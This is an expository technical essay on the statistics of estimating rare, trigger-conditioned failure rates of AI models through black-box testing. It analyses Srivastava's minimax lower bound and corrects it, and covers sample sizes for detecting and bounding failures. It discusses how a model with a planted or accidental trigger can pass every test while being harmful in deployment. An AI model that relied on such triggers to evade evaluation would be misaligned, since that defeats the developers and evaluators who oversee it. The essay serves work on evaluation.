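# How many black-box tests it takes to estimate a rare, trigger-conditioned failure rate

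## What is being estimated, and what the tester can see

In black-box testing, a tester sends inputs to an AI model and scores its outputs without examining its internal computations. Developers and outside evaluators rely on such tests when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If a model behaves badly on only a small set of inputs, the tests may include none of them, and a harmful model can pass every test.

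This is a practical concern because typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Training doesn't rule out rare failures either. Developers train models to do well on average over some distribution of inputs, and Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a model with a good average can still produce very bad outputs on very rare inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also attributes this weakness to training for average performance.

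### A model with a rare trigger

The problem compares a safe model with a second model that gives the same answers except on a small set of inputs, called its trigger set. The test trigger rate, ε, is the probability that a randomly drawn test input is in the trigger set. The deployment trigger rate, δ, is the same probability for an input the model receives in use. The two rates can differ greatly because test inputs and user inputs come from different sources.

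To express harm as a number, the tester scores each output with a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst outcome on the scale). Let ℓ₁ be the unsafe model's expected loss on trigger inputs and ℓ₀ its expected loss on all other inputs. The loss gap, L, is the difference ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. What the tester wants to know is the deployment risk, the model's expected loss on deployment inputs:

R = δℓ₁ + (1 − δ)ℓ₀

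Since ℓ₁ = ℓ₀ + L, this simplifies to R = ℓ₀ + δL, where ℓ₀ is the baseline that the safe model shares and δL is the extra harm from triggers.

The running example is a model with ε = 0.001, δ = 0.2 and L = 0.9. One test input in a thousand is a trigger, as is one deployment input in five. For simplicity, we set ℓ₀ = 0, so ℓ₁ = 0.9. The deployment risk is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is 200 times the expected loss on test inputs, 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. The safe counterpart has a loss of 0 on both test and deployment inputs.

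Someone who plants a trigger on purpose can produce a gap this wide between ε and δ, but it also arises with no ill intent. A developer might test a chat model almost entirely on civil prompts and then release it to a public that often types abuse. If the model handles abusive prompts badly, those prompts are its trigger set. Similarly, a self-driving car might be tested on very few snow scenes, though its owner in a northern city drives in snow every day in January. Wu and Hilton add that an adversary can widen the gap, since users who search for "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safety training) make rare inputs common.

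In most of the mathematics, the tester is a passive evaluator who draws m inputs independently from a fixed test distribution and sees the model's outputs. An adaptive evaluator may instead choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. Neither has a list of the triggers or knows in advance which of the two models is answering.

### The chance of missing every trigger

A single random test misses the trigger set with probability 1 − ε. The tests are independent, so all m of them miss with probability (1 − ε)^m. For small ε this is close to e^(−mε), so it depends almost entirely on the product mε. This product, the expected trigger exposure, is the average number of trigger inputs among m random tests.

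For the running example, with ε = 0.001:

| Random tests (m) | Expected trigger exposure (mε) | Probability that every test misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0045% |

In the middle row, a thousand tests against a one-in-a-thousand trigger yield one trigger on average, but more than a third of testers who ran such a series would see none. In deployment, ten inputs to the same model contain at least one trigger with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

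When every test misses the trigger, the model gives the same outputs as the safe model would on those inputs, so even a careful reading of the transcripts cannot distinguish the two.

### Seeing, bounding, measuring, estimating

People who ask whether a model has been tested enough may have any of four tasks in mind.

The easiest goal is to see one failure. Suppose the 700th test returns a harmful answer. The tester now knows that the model can fail, which may be reason enough to hold back a release, but knows little about how often it does. The same holds for red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that break a model. Finding an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

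Bounding the failure rate means setting an upper limit on it at a stated confidence level. A tester can do this without seeing a failure, because a long series of tests with no observed failures makes high failure rates implausible. The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and the true rate could still be zero.

To measure the rate to within, say, a fifth of its true value, the tester needs to observe a fair number of failures. Wu and Hilton explain that the average over n random inputs easily estimates a failure probability well above 1/n. If the probability is far below 1/n, that average is almost always 0, so the tester cannot use it to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters to a developer planning billions of queries, because a failure is a realistic possibility at 10⁻¹⁰ and extremely unlikely at 10⁻²⁰.

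Even a perfect measurement of the test failure rate does not determine deployment risk, which also depends on what inputs users send. The model in the running example has an expected loss of 0.0009 on test inputs. If users' inputs resemble the test inputs, the deployment risk is also 0.0009, but if one in five user inputs is a trigger, it is 0.18. The test results would be the same in both cases, so some information about δ has to come from elsewhere, such as a trial release or an assumption about how much deployment can differ from testing.

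Jones and colleagues draw a related distinction between a shift in the input distribution and an increase in the number of inputs. They study the case where test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and ask whether any of n deployment queries will produce the behaviour. A large number of queries can make this likely even when the behaviour is rare. At a failure rate of one in a million, the probability of at least one failure in a million independent queries is about 63%. When a single failure would be catastrophic, that probability matters more than the average loss per input. Deployment risk, as defined above, is the average. To estimate the probability of at least one failure, a developer must also know how many queries to expect.

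### Chance in the input and chance in the output

So far, the only randomness has been in which input arrives. Language models add a second source because they usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to a set of probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one run and harmful instructions on the next.

Researchers on rare failures have studied both kinds, under similar titles. Wu and Hilton run their models at temperature 0, where the model always picks its likeliest next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and ask how often the model's random choices produce the rare event. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise concerns the probability of a harmful output for a given query. Jones and colleagues combine the two by giving each query an "elicitation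 probability", the chance that a sampled output shows the behaviour, and studying how that probability varies across queries. ε cannot be estimated from work on fixed prompts alone, because even a very precise figure for one prompt is no evidence about prompts that nobody tried.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a test score into the data variance, which comes from drawing some questions and not others, and the prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question. If the loss of 0.9 on triggers in the running example means a complete failure (loss 1) on nine runs in ten and a harmless answer (loss 0) on the tenth, the data variance is 0.9² × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.00081, and the prediction variance is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.00009. About nine-tenths of the total variance therefore comes from which inputs are drawn.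 A tester who runs the same thousand prompts fifty times each can average away only the remaining tenth, and if those prompts contain no trigger, the extra 49,000 runs will not find one.

In Wang's own measurements, by contrast, prediction noise is typically larger than data noise. Wang measured differences between two models on the same benchmark questions, where much of the difficulty is common to both models and cancels. The effect of a rare trigger that only one of the models has does not cancel.

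The distinction also matters because two models with the same failure rate can have very different deployment risks. Consider a second model that fails with probability 0.0009 on any input. If each model is run once on each of m random inputs, the number of failures has the same distribution for both. But the second model's deployment risk is 0.0009 in any deployment, while the risk for the model with the trigger is 0.18. Running each input ten times would help to tell them apart, because the model with the trigger would fail about nine times in ten on a trigger input, while the second model would hardly ever fail twice on the same input. This works only if the tested inputs include a trigger.

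### How far apart two test records are

How well a tester can tell the safe model from the unsafe one depends on how much the probability distributions of their test records differ. Total variation distance measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same result.

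Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh illustrate total variation distance with two biased coins, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads differs by 0.2 between the coins, and no event has a larger difference, so the total variation distance is 0.2. Suppose someone picks one of the coins at random, tosses it once and asks which it was. The best rule is to guess the first coin after heads and the second after tails, which is right 60% of the time. In general, the best guess is right with probability one half plus half the distance.

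More tosses make the guesser more accurate, and the same definition of distance still applies. According to course notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, one can treat n samples as a single sample from a larger distribution whose outcomes are whole sequences. For a hundred tosses of these coins, the distance is about 0.96, and the guesser is right about 98% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the two models. If both receive the same random inputs, their records can differ only when at least one input is a trigger, so the total variation distance between the records is at most the probability of a hit, 1 − (1 − ε)^m. In the running example, this bound is 0.095 after 100 tests, so a tester who must say which model is answering can be right at most 54.8% of the time, less often than the guesser who saw a single coin toss. After 1,000 tests the limit is 81.6%. The models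 are harder to tell apart than the coins because every toss provides some evidence, while the models differ, though greatly, on only one input in a thousand.

### Why the error is a worst case over models

The tester wants to estimate the deployment risk, not just guess between two models. An estimator is any rule that turns a test record into a figure for that risk, and its error is the distance between the figure and the true risk. Usually no estimator has the smallest error on every model, a point that *Introduction to Minimax Optimality* (Kandasamy, Lin and Zhao, 2023) makes about estimation in general. For example, a rule that ignores the data and always answers 0.18 is exactly right for the model in the running example but badly wrong for its safe counterpart, and the reverse is true of a rule that always answers 0.

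The minimax approach deals with this by scoring each estimator on its largest expected error across the models under consideration. The minimax error is the smallest score that any estimator achieves. *Minimax Theory* (Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman, 2010) describes the theory as a set of techniques for finding this minimum worst-case behaviour. With no tests and only the two example models to consider, the best estimate is 0.09, halfway between their deployment risks of 0 and 0.18. It is off by 0.09 for either model, and any other fixed estimate has a larger error for one of them.

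The worst-case error may come from a model that no ordinary training run would produce. A tester who knew how common rare triggers are among real models could weight the cases accordingly and expect smaller errors. Wu and Hilton's point about average loss is a reason to keep models with rare triggers on the list, but it doesn't establish what share of trained models have them. The worst-case error can be calculated without that share, but it only limits the accuracy a testing procedure can guarantee for every model on the list. Even when the minimax error is large, the same procedure may do well on most of the models developers actually build.

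## The lower bound for testing on random inputs

Whatever estimator a tester uses, m random tests leave some error in the worst case. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a formula for how large that error must be. For a passive evaluator,

worst-case expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The worst case is taken over only two models, a safe one and an unsafe one that behaves identically except on a trigger set. If the expected trigger exposure mε is at most 1/6, the error is at least (5/24)δL, about a fifth of the extra harm that the triggers cause.

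The limit also holds for any longer list that includes these two models, because adding models to a list cannot lower an estimator's largest error.

The result, Theorem 4.1 in the preprint, is correct, but some steps of its proof need small repairs. A slightly different argument doubles the constant from 1/4 to 1/2. With that constant, the formula is the exact minimax error for the two models if their outputs on triggers never coincide.

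### Le Cam's two-point method

The proof uses Lucien Le Cam's method, for which Srivastava cites Tsybakov's textbook *Introduction to Nonparametric Estimation* (2009) and Yu's chapter *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (1997). The method is to find two possible truths that differ a lot in the quantity of interest but produce almost the same data. As *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) explains, an estimator that was accurate under both truths could be used to tell them apart reliably. If the data are too similar for that, no such estimator exists.

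In *Le Cam's two-point method*, Han (2021) calls this method the simplest tool for lower bounds based on testing, and says it works better when the target is low-dimensional. The hard part is usually finding a suitable pair. Here the target is a single number, the deployment risk, and a rare trigger gives us a suitable pair of models. In the running example, their risks are 0 and 0.18, but they give the same answer on 999 of every 1,000 test inputs.

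The proof must establish how similar the two models' test records are and how much their risks differ, then combine these results.

### One random test

On a non-trigger input, the two models' outputs have the same distribution, so the probability of any event is the same for both. On a trigger input the probabilities can differ by at most 1, since no two probabilities differ by more. A random test input is a trigger with probability ε, so on average over inputs the difference is at most

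(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε

The total variation distance between the two models' results on a single test is therefore at most ε.

Srivastava writes this step for events that depend only on the output, but a tester also sees the input. Suppose the trigger inputs are yes-or-no questions. The safe model answers yes to half of them and no to the other half, and the unsafe model reverses every answer. Both models answer yes equally often, so a tester could not separate them from a list of outputs alone, but could by reading the questions too. Running the same argument on pairs of input and output fixes this. For each input, we compare the two models' probabilities of producing an output that puts the pair in the event, then average over inputs, and the limit is again ε.

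### Many random tests

To extend the result to m tests, Srivastava uses a coupling, a joint experiment that produces one result from each of two distributions. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) states that in any coupling, the two results differ with probability at least the total variation distance. This is because when the results agree, an event happens for both or for neither, so only disagreements can make the event more likely under one distribution than under the other.

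For the two models, a suitable coupling is easy to describe. Give both the same random input, and on every non-trigger input let them share the random choices that determine the output, so that they return the same answer. Each model, looked at alone, behaves just as it would in an ordinary test. Repeat this m times with independent inputs. The two records agree whenever no input is a trigger, which gives the limit stated in the previous section:

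total variation distance after m tests ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^m

Srivastava reaches the same inequality by taking the best possible coupling for one test and making m independent copies of it. Statisticians call this kind of step from one sample to many tensorization. *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) combined the same inequality with Le Cam's method to prove a limit on how accurately anyone can locate a geometric shape or its boundary from sample points.

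Adding up the distances for the separate tests gives a cruder upper limit, mε, which Kontorovich (2024) calls trivial in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*. After 1,000 tests in the running example, this limit equals 1, which rules nothing out, whereas the coupling gives 0.632.

The rest of the proof is easier to follow in terms of overlap, which is 1 minus the total variation distance. The overlap equals the sum, over all possible records, of the smaller of each record's two probabilities. For one toss of the 60% and 40% coins described earlier, the smaller probability is 0.4 for heads and 0.4 for tails, so the overlap is 0.8. For the two models, the overlap after m tests is at least (1 − ε)^m.

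### The gap between the two risks

The unsafe model's deployment risk is ℓ₀ + δL. Srivastava takes the safe model's risk to be ℓ₀, which makes the gap δL.

This assumes that the safe model does as well on trigger inputs as on all others, but some triggers, such as abusive prompts, could be harder for any chat model. If the safe model in the running example had an expected loss of 0.3 on triggers, the gap would be 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.12 instead of 0.18. The theorem still holds if L is the difference between the two models' expected losses on trigger inputs. In the running example the safe model has no loss on any input, so L is 0.9 under either definition.

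Srivastava's theorem also allows triggers to be more common in deployment than δ. That only widens the gap, and with it the error.

### From overlap to error

Suppose a fair coin toss selects one of the two models, and the tester estimates its risk from m tests. Srivastava turns this estimate into a guess about which model was selected. The guess is "safe" if the estimate is below the midpoint between the two risks and "unsafe" otherwise. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint, so it is off by at least half the gap between the two risks.

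The best possible guess is wrong with probability equal to half the overlap, a fact that the lecture notes *Minimax Lower Bounds* also derive. The average error over the two models is therefore at least

(δL/2) × (1 − ε)^m / 2 = (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so the same limit holds for the worse of the two models, which completes the proof. Srivastava justifies this last step by claiming that the minimax error in any two-candidate problem equals the best average error under equal weights. That stronger claim isn't true in general, but the proof doesn't need it.

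The simpler form of the theorem follows from Bernoulli's inequality, (1 − ε)^m ≥ 1 − mε. When mε is at most 1/6, the right-hand side is at least 5/6, so a quarter of it is at least 5/24.

### Why the constant can be 1/2

Srivastava's argument counts an error of half the gap when the guess is wrong and no error when it is right. But an estimate on the correct side of the midpoint can still be far from the true rate. In the running example, a tester who reports 0.08 counts as having guessed "safe", and even if that guess is right, the estimate is off by 0.08.

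A better argument counts the error in both cases. Let R₀ and R₁ be the two risks. For any estimate a,

|a − R₀| + |a − R₁| ≥ R₁ − R₀

because the distances from a point to the two ends of an interval add up to at least the interval's length. An estimate of 0.05, for example, is 0.05 from one risk and 0.13 from the other, and the sum is 0.18.

The tester must give the same estimate for the same record, whichever model produced it. Consider a record r that has probability P₀(r) under the safe model and P₁(r) under the unsafe one. Its contribution to the sum of the two expected errors is

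P₀(r)|a − R₀| + P₁(r)|a − R₁|

and this is at least the smaller of the two probabilities times the gap. Adding up over all records, the two expected errors sum to at least the overlap times the gap. The larger of them is at least half the sum, so

worst-case expected error ≥ (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m

Han states the inequality in this form for general losses. The better constant also appears in a blog post that Srivastava cites, *paper a (long time period)* (2009), which discusses Yu's chapter and gives Le Cam's lemma with an error of half the gap times the overlap.

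Weaker versions of the bound are also common. *le cam method* (2024) has a constant of 1/4 when the error is an absolute difference. *Rates of convergence for robust geometric inference* (2015) credits Yu with a version that has a constant of 1/8 and an exponent of 2m instead of m. For the running example after 1,000 tests, the versions with constants 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give errors of at least 0.033, 0.017 and 0.003. All three bounds are true, but someone who took the lowest as the actual error would underestimate it by a factor of ten.

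Srivastava's wrong-guess argument also gives a lower bound on the probability of a large error. For at least one of the two models, the estimate is off by half the gap or more with probability at least half the overlap. After 1,000 tests in the running example, that means an error of 0.09 or more at least 18% of the time.

### A rule that attains the limit

Srivastava lists matching upper bounds, meaning estimators whose error is as small as the lower bound allows, as an open question. For the two models in the theorem, a simple rule provides one. Suppose that their outputs on trigger inputs never coincide, that the trigger rates are exactly ε and δ, and that the tester knows both candidate models and so knows which inputs are triggers. The tester proceeds as follows:

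- If any test input was a trigger, its output shows which model is answering, and the tester reports that model's risk.
- If no test input was a trigger, the tester reports the midpoint between the two risks.

The tester makes no error when the tests include a trigger input. Otherwise the error is δL/2. Under either model, the tests include no trigger input with probability (1 − ε)^m, so the expected error is (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m. This equals the lower bound, so the rule is optimal and the formula is the exact minimax error for this pair.

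The rule requires knowing δL in advance, and test results cannot provide it. Srivastava remarks elsewhere in the preprint that, with enough tests, the error of the plain average of the observed losses shrinks exponentially as mε grows. This is wrong when ε and δ differ, because the average estimates the risk on test inputs, which is 0.0009 for the unsafe model in the running example. More tests bring the average closer to 0.0009, which is about 0.179 below the deployment risk.

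### When the tester cannot recognise a trigger input

Most testers have no list of triggers. They would notice a harmful output, but they can't tell a safe answer to a trigger input from any other safe answer. The safe model always produces a clean record, one with no observed failure. A tester who reported 0.09 after every clean record would therefore be wrong by 0.09 about the safe model, however many tests they ran.

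It's better to report a lower figure as the tests accumulate. Write q for (1 − ε)^m, and suppose that the tester reports ℓ₀ + t after a clean record and ℓ₀ + δL after a failure. The expected error is t for the safe model and q(δL − t) for the unsafe one. Raising t makes the safe model's error larger and lowering t makes the unsafe model's error larger, so the best choice makes them equal:

t = δL × q/(1 + q)

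After 1,000 tests in the running example, q is 0.368 and the error is 0.048, compared with 0.033 for a tester who can recognise the triggers. If the trigger set could equally well be anywhere in a very large space of inputs, no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.048. A clean record then has the same distribution whether it comes from the safe model or the unsafe one, so for any estimator, the error on the unsafe model plus q times the error on the safe model is at least qδL. At least one of the two errors must therefore reach qδL/(1 + q), which is always less than twice the error with known triggers.

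### The figures for the running example

With ε = 0.001 and δL = 0.18, the formulas give these worst-case expected errors:

| Random tests (m) | Probability of no trigger input | Srivastava's lower bound | Exact error, triggers known | Exact error, triggers could be anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 166 | 84.7% | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
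| 1,504 | 22.2% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 2,197 | 11.1% | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 2,832 | 5.9% | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Answering δL/2 without running any tests gives an error of 0.09, which is the baseline for the other rows. The largest number of tests with mε at most 1/6 is 166. These tests cut the error to 0.076, a reduction of about 15%, or to only 0.083 if the tester cannot recognise triggers. The simple form of Srivastava's theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.0375 for 166 tests, which is less than half of either error.

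The choice of constant also changes how many tests a tester would plan. When ε is 0.001, Srivastava's constant gives a lower bound of 1,504 tests for bringing the error down to 0.01. The sharp constant raises this bound to 2,197, and a tester who doesn't know where the triggers are needs 2,832. The sharp constant adds 693 tests, which is the number it takes to halve (1 − ε)^m. In general, each halving takes about 0.69/ε tests, somewhat fewer than the 1/ε tests it takes on average to find the first trigger.

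The exact solution also shows that the lower bound needs its condition on mε. The abstract on the preprint's public listing, dated 19 February 2026, omits the condition and states that any estimator has an error of at least (5/24)δL. In the running example, that would be at least 0.0375 after any number of tests, but the midpoint rule's error is 0.033 after 1,000 tests, and the unconditional bound fails from 876 tests onwards. The full text, dated 20 February, includes the condition in its abstract and theorem, but its conclusion applies the same figure whenever mε stays below some constant. That is too broad, because at mε = 5 the exact error with known triggers is about 0.003δL.

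### When outputs on triggers overlap

Srivastava assumes that the two models' outputs on any trigger input are completely different, so one such output would show which model produced it. The preprint uses this assumption only to derive the one-test limit, but both that limit and the lower bound hold without it, because the two models' probabilities of any event on a trigger input differ by at most 1 whether or not their outputs overlap. Overlap makes the task harder, since the tester learns less from each trigger. Only the matching rule needs the assumption, because it identifies the model from a single trigger input.

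A separate result in the preprint, Proposition 9.1, covers partial overlap. Let the total variation distance between the two models' outputs on each trigger input be at most c. The one-test step then gives a distance of at most cε, and the rest of the argument carries over:

worst-case expected error ≥ (δL/2)(1 − cε)^m

The printed proposition instead assumes that the distance on triggers is at least c and concludes that the one-test distance is at most cε, which does not follow. For example, with c = 0.5, outputs on triggers that never coincide have a distance of 1, which satisfies the assumption, but the one-test distance is then ε, which is more than 0.5ε. The proof uses "at most c", so the error is only in the statement.

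It also gives the passive limit as (5/24)cδL, but no step of the proof produces the factor of c. L already accounts for the fact that a model that departs only slightly from its safe counterpart can do only slightly more harm. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so two output distributions at a distance of at most c have expected losses that differ by at most c, and L can't exceed c. Multiplying by c therefore counts the same limit twice.

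In the version of the running example where the unsafe model fails completely on nine trigger runs in ten, c and L are both 0.9. After 1,000 tests the error is at least 0.037, a little more than the 0.033 when every trigger run shows a failure, because a tester can now hit a trigger and see nothing wrong. If the unsafe model failed on only one trigger run in ten, the gap would shrink to 0.02, but the tester would learn more slowly, and the lower bound would take 6,932 tests to fall by half instead of 693.

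When outputs overlap, the coupling step can also understate how similar the records are. For example, in one pair of models, the safe model never gives a harmful answer on triggers and the unsafe model does so 10% of the time, while in a second pair the rates are 45% and 55%. Both pairs have c = 0.1, so the coupling guarantees each an overlap of at least 0.37 after 10,000 tests. This bound is accurate for the first pair, because a single harmful answer identifies the unsafe model. The overlap for the second pair is about 0.75, because 10,000 tests contain only about ten triggers, and ten answers are too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 45% from one of 55%.

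Kontorovich shows that this is unavoidable for any method that uses only the one-test distances. In the worst case, the best upper and lower limits on the distance after m tests differ by a factor of about √m. According to *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026), the classical way to characterise how many samples are needed uses the Hellinger distance instead. The square of this distance is 1 minus the sum, over all outcomes, of the square root of the product of the outcome's two probabilities. The number of tests needed to tell two models apart grows roughly as 1 divided by this square, so the pair at 45% and 55% needs about ten times as many tests as the pair at 0% and 10%. Srivastava's bound is valid for both pairs, but for the pair at 45% and 55% it greatly overstates what a tester could achieve.

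### When ordinary answers differ too

The most important assumption is that the two models behave identically on every non-trigger input, which Srivastava calls unobservability. If this fails even slightly, every test gives the tester some evidence, rather than only one test in a thousand.

Suppose the training that created the trigger also made the unsafe model open 1% of its ordinary answers with a phrase that the safe model never uses. In 1,000 tests of the unsafe model, the phrase has a more than 99.99% chance of appearing at least once. A tester who knows that only the unsafe model uses the phrase can identify that model without hitting a trigger, and the lower bound on the error drops from 0.033 to about 0.000001.

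The type of difference matters as well as its size. If the safe model used the phrase in 50% of its ordinary answers and the unsafe model in 51%, the distance on each ordinary input would again be 0.01. But 1,000 tests would produce about 500 uses from the safe model and 510 from the unsafe one, and chance variation could easily hide that difference. The lower bound would fall only from 0.033 to about 0.025.

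Proposition 9.1 relaxes the assumption about trigger inputs but still requires identical behaviour on all others, so it doesn't handle such partial leakage, although Srivastava says it does. Allowing a distance of up to η on each non-trigger input raises the one-test limit from ε to ε + (1 − ε)η. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 tests, the guaranteed overlap is about 0.00002, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing, even for models as hard to tell apart as the pair at 50% and 51%.

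Some practical defences against backdoors (triggers planted on purpose) look for this kind of leakage. Srivastava notes that these defences rely on an assumption that the theorem's unsafe model violates by design, and that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such hidden triggers. The size of any leak in a particular trained model has to be measured.

A leak helps only a tester who can interpret it. In the example with the verbal habit, the tester knew both candidate models, so they knew the phrase was linked to the trigger. Someone testing an unfamiliar model would see an odd phrase in 1% of its answers and have no reason to connect it with harm. If the list of possible models still includes one pair with identical ordinary answers, the original lower bound applies to the whole list. To get by with fewer tests, a tester needs grounds for ruling out every such pair, such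 as evidence that training cannot create a trigger without recognisably changing the model's ordinary answers.

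## How many tests suffice to see, bound or measure a rare failure

If test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, the deployment trigger rate δ equals the test trigger rate ε, and the tester needs no separate information about users.

The number of random tests a passive evaluator needs depends on the task. If one input in a thousand contains the trigger, about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but measuring the failure rate to within 10% of its true value takes about 384,000.

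For simplicity, we assume that every trigger input produces a failure that the tester recognises, so the failure rate is ε. If the model failed on only nine in ten trigger runs, the rate would be 0.9ε, and any count proportional to 1/ε would rise by about 11%.

### Seeing one failure

Let w be the average number of tests up to and including the first failure. The tester always runs one test. With probability 1 − ε that test passes and the wait starts again, so w = 1 + (1 − ε)w, which gives w = 1/ε. For ε = 0.001, w is 1,000 tests.

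Individual waits vary a lot around this average. Half of all testers would see a failure within 693 tests, while about one in twenty would still have seen none after 2,995. Because the tests are independent, someone who has already run 1,000 clean tests on this model would still need another 1,000 tests on average to see a failure.

To have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing a failure, the tester needs (1 − ε)^m to be at most η. Taking logarithms gives

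m ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − ε))

Since −ln(1 − ε) is slightly larger than ε, ln(1/η)/ε tests are always enough. Srivastava gives this formula and the average wait in Theorem 6.1. The proof shows only that this many tests suffice, although the theorem says that detection "requires" them. At ε = 0.001, Srivastava's figures are 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of detection and 4,606 for 99%, while the exact minimums are 2,995 and 4,603.

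The difference is larger for common failures. If half of all inputs are triggers, the formula gives six tests for 95%, but five are enough. A correct necessary condition is m ≥ (1 − ε)ln(1/η)/ε, because −ln(1 − ε) is at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.001 and 95%, this gives 2,993 tests, so when triggers are rare, the number of tests in the formula is nearly necessary as well as sufficient.

A model can also have several unrelated triggers, and seeing one failure doesn't reveal the others. With ten separate triggers, each at a rate of 0.001, it takes 100 tests on average to see the first failure but 2,929 to see all ten kinds. More than a third of those 2,929 tests come after the ninth kind has appeared.

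### The rule of three

A tester who has seen no failure can still set an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, a series of n tests is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester rules out every rate that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest rate that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this the rule of three in their medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In one of their examples, retold in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), none of 167 patients had a reaction, so the upper limit on the reaction rate is 3/167, or about 1.8%.

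Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series, which by the rule corresponds to about 750 and 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues point out that the higher limit reflects the limited evidence from the smaller series, not a more dangerous operation.

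The approximation is good even for short series. After 20 clean tests the rule gives 15%, and the exact limit is 14%.

Seeing a rare failure and bounding its rate require the same number of tests because both use the same equation. With 2,995 tests, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the rate is 0.001. If all 2,995 tests pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.001.

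The 95% describes how the procedure performs over repeated use. If many testers each ran 2,995 tests on the model in the running example, about one in twenty would get a clean record and report a limit just below the true rate. The 95% is not the probability that a particular model with a clean record is safe. That probability also depends on how likely the model was to be unsafe before testing.

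### When some tests fail

The Clopper-Pearson limit extends this reasoning to records with failures. After k failures in n tests, the 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. With k = 0 this is the exact form of the rule of three. Some software instead reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% error probability on each side and so gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n when there are no failures.

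GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use the Clopper-Pearson limit to test control policies that a vendor supplies as a black box. They chose it over the normal approximation, which is unreliable when the failure rate is close to 0 or 1. That approximation estimates the margin of error from the observed failure rate. If a policy passes every test, the observed rate and the margin are both 0, and the tester would conclude that the policy never fails.

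The limit holds at any sample size and any true rate, as long as the tests are independent and come from the same distribution. To meet this condition, GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a new random state before every run. Prompt sets can easily violate it. Suppose 3,000 prompts consist of 100 scenarios, each in 30 wordings, and the wording never affects whether the model fails. The tester then has only 100 independent results, and if the model never fails, the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.1%.

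Someone who sets a pass mark has to consider good models as well as bad ones. The table shows three tests of whether a failure rate is below 0.001. Each gives a model that fails at exactly that rate a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Tests | Chance that a model with a rate of 0.0001 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% |

If the tester allows no failures, they will reject about a quarter of models whose failure rate is a tenth of the permitted maximum. Allowing two failures makes this much less likely but roughly doubles the number of tests.

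The tester must choose the row before starting. Suppose they plan 2,995 tests, see one failure, and then extend the series to 4,742 because that row allows one. A model with a failure rate of 0.001 can now pass with either no failures in the first 2,995 tests or one in all 4,742, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, explain that a classical confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. They use confidence sequences instead, which are wider but remain valid whenever the tester stops.

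### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have long faced this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement that a system fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 114,155 years with ten copies running in parallel, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that stopping at the first failure leaves a large chance of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one.

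Their calculation treats each input as an independent trial with a constant failure probability, as the passive evaluator does. The number of inputs per mission therefore matters. A flight control program that reads ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so the requirement allows a failure probability of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A system that receives one input a month, and that a tester can run in a tenth of a second, could meet the same requirement after 16 days of testing. A safety target for a language model needs a stated unit for the same reason. If a typical conversation has 20 queries, one failure per million conversations means one per 20 million queries.

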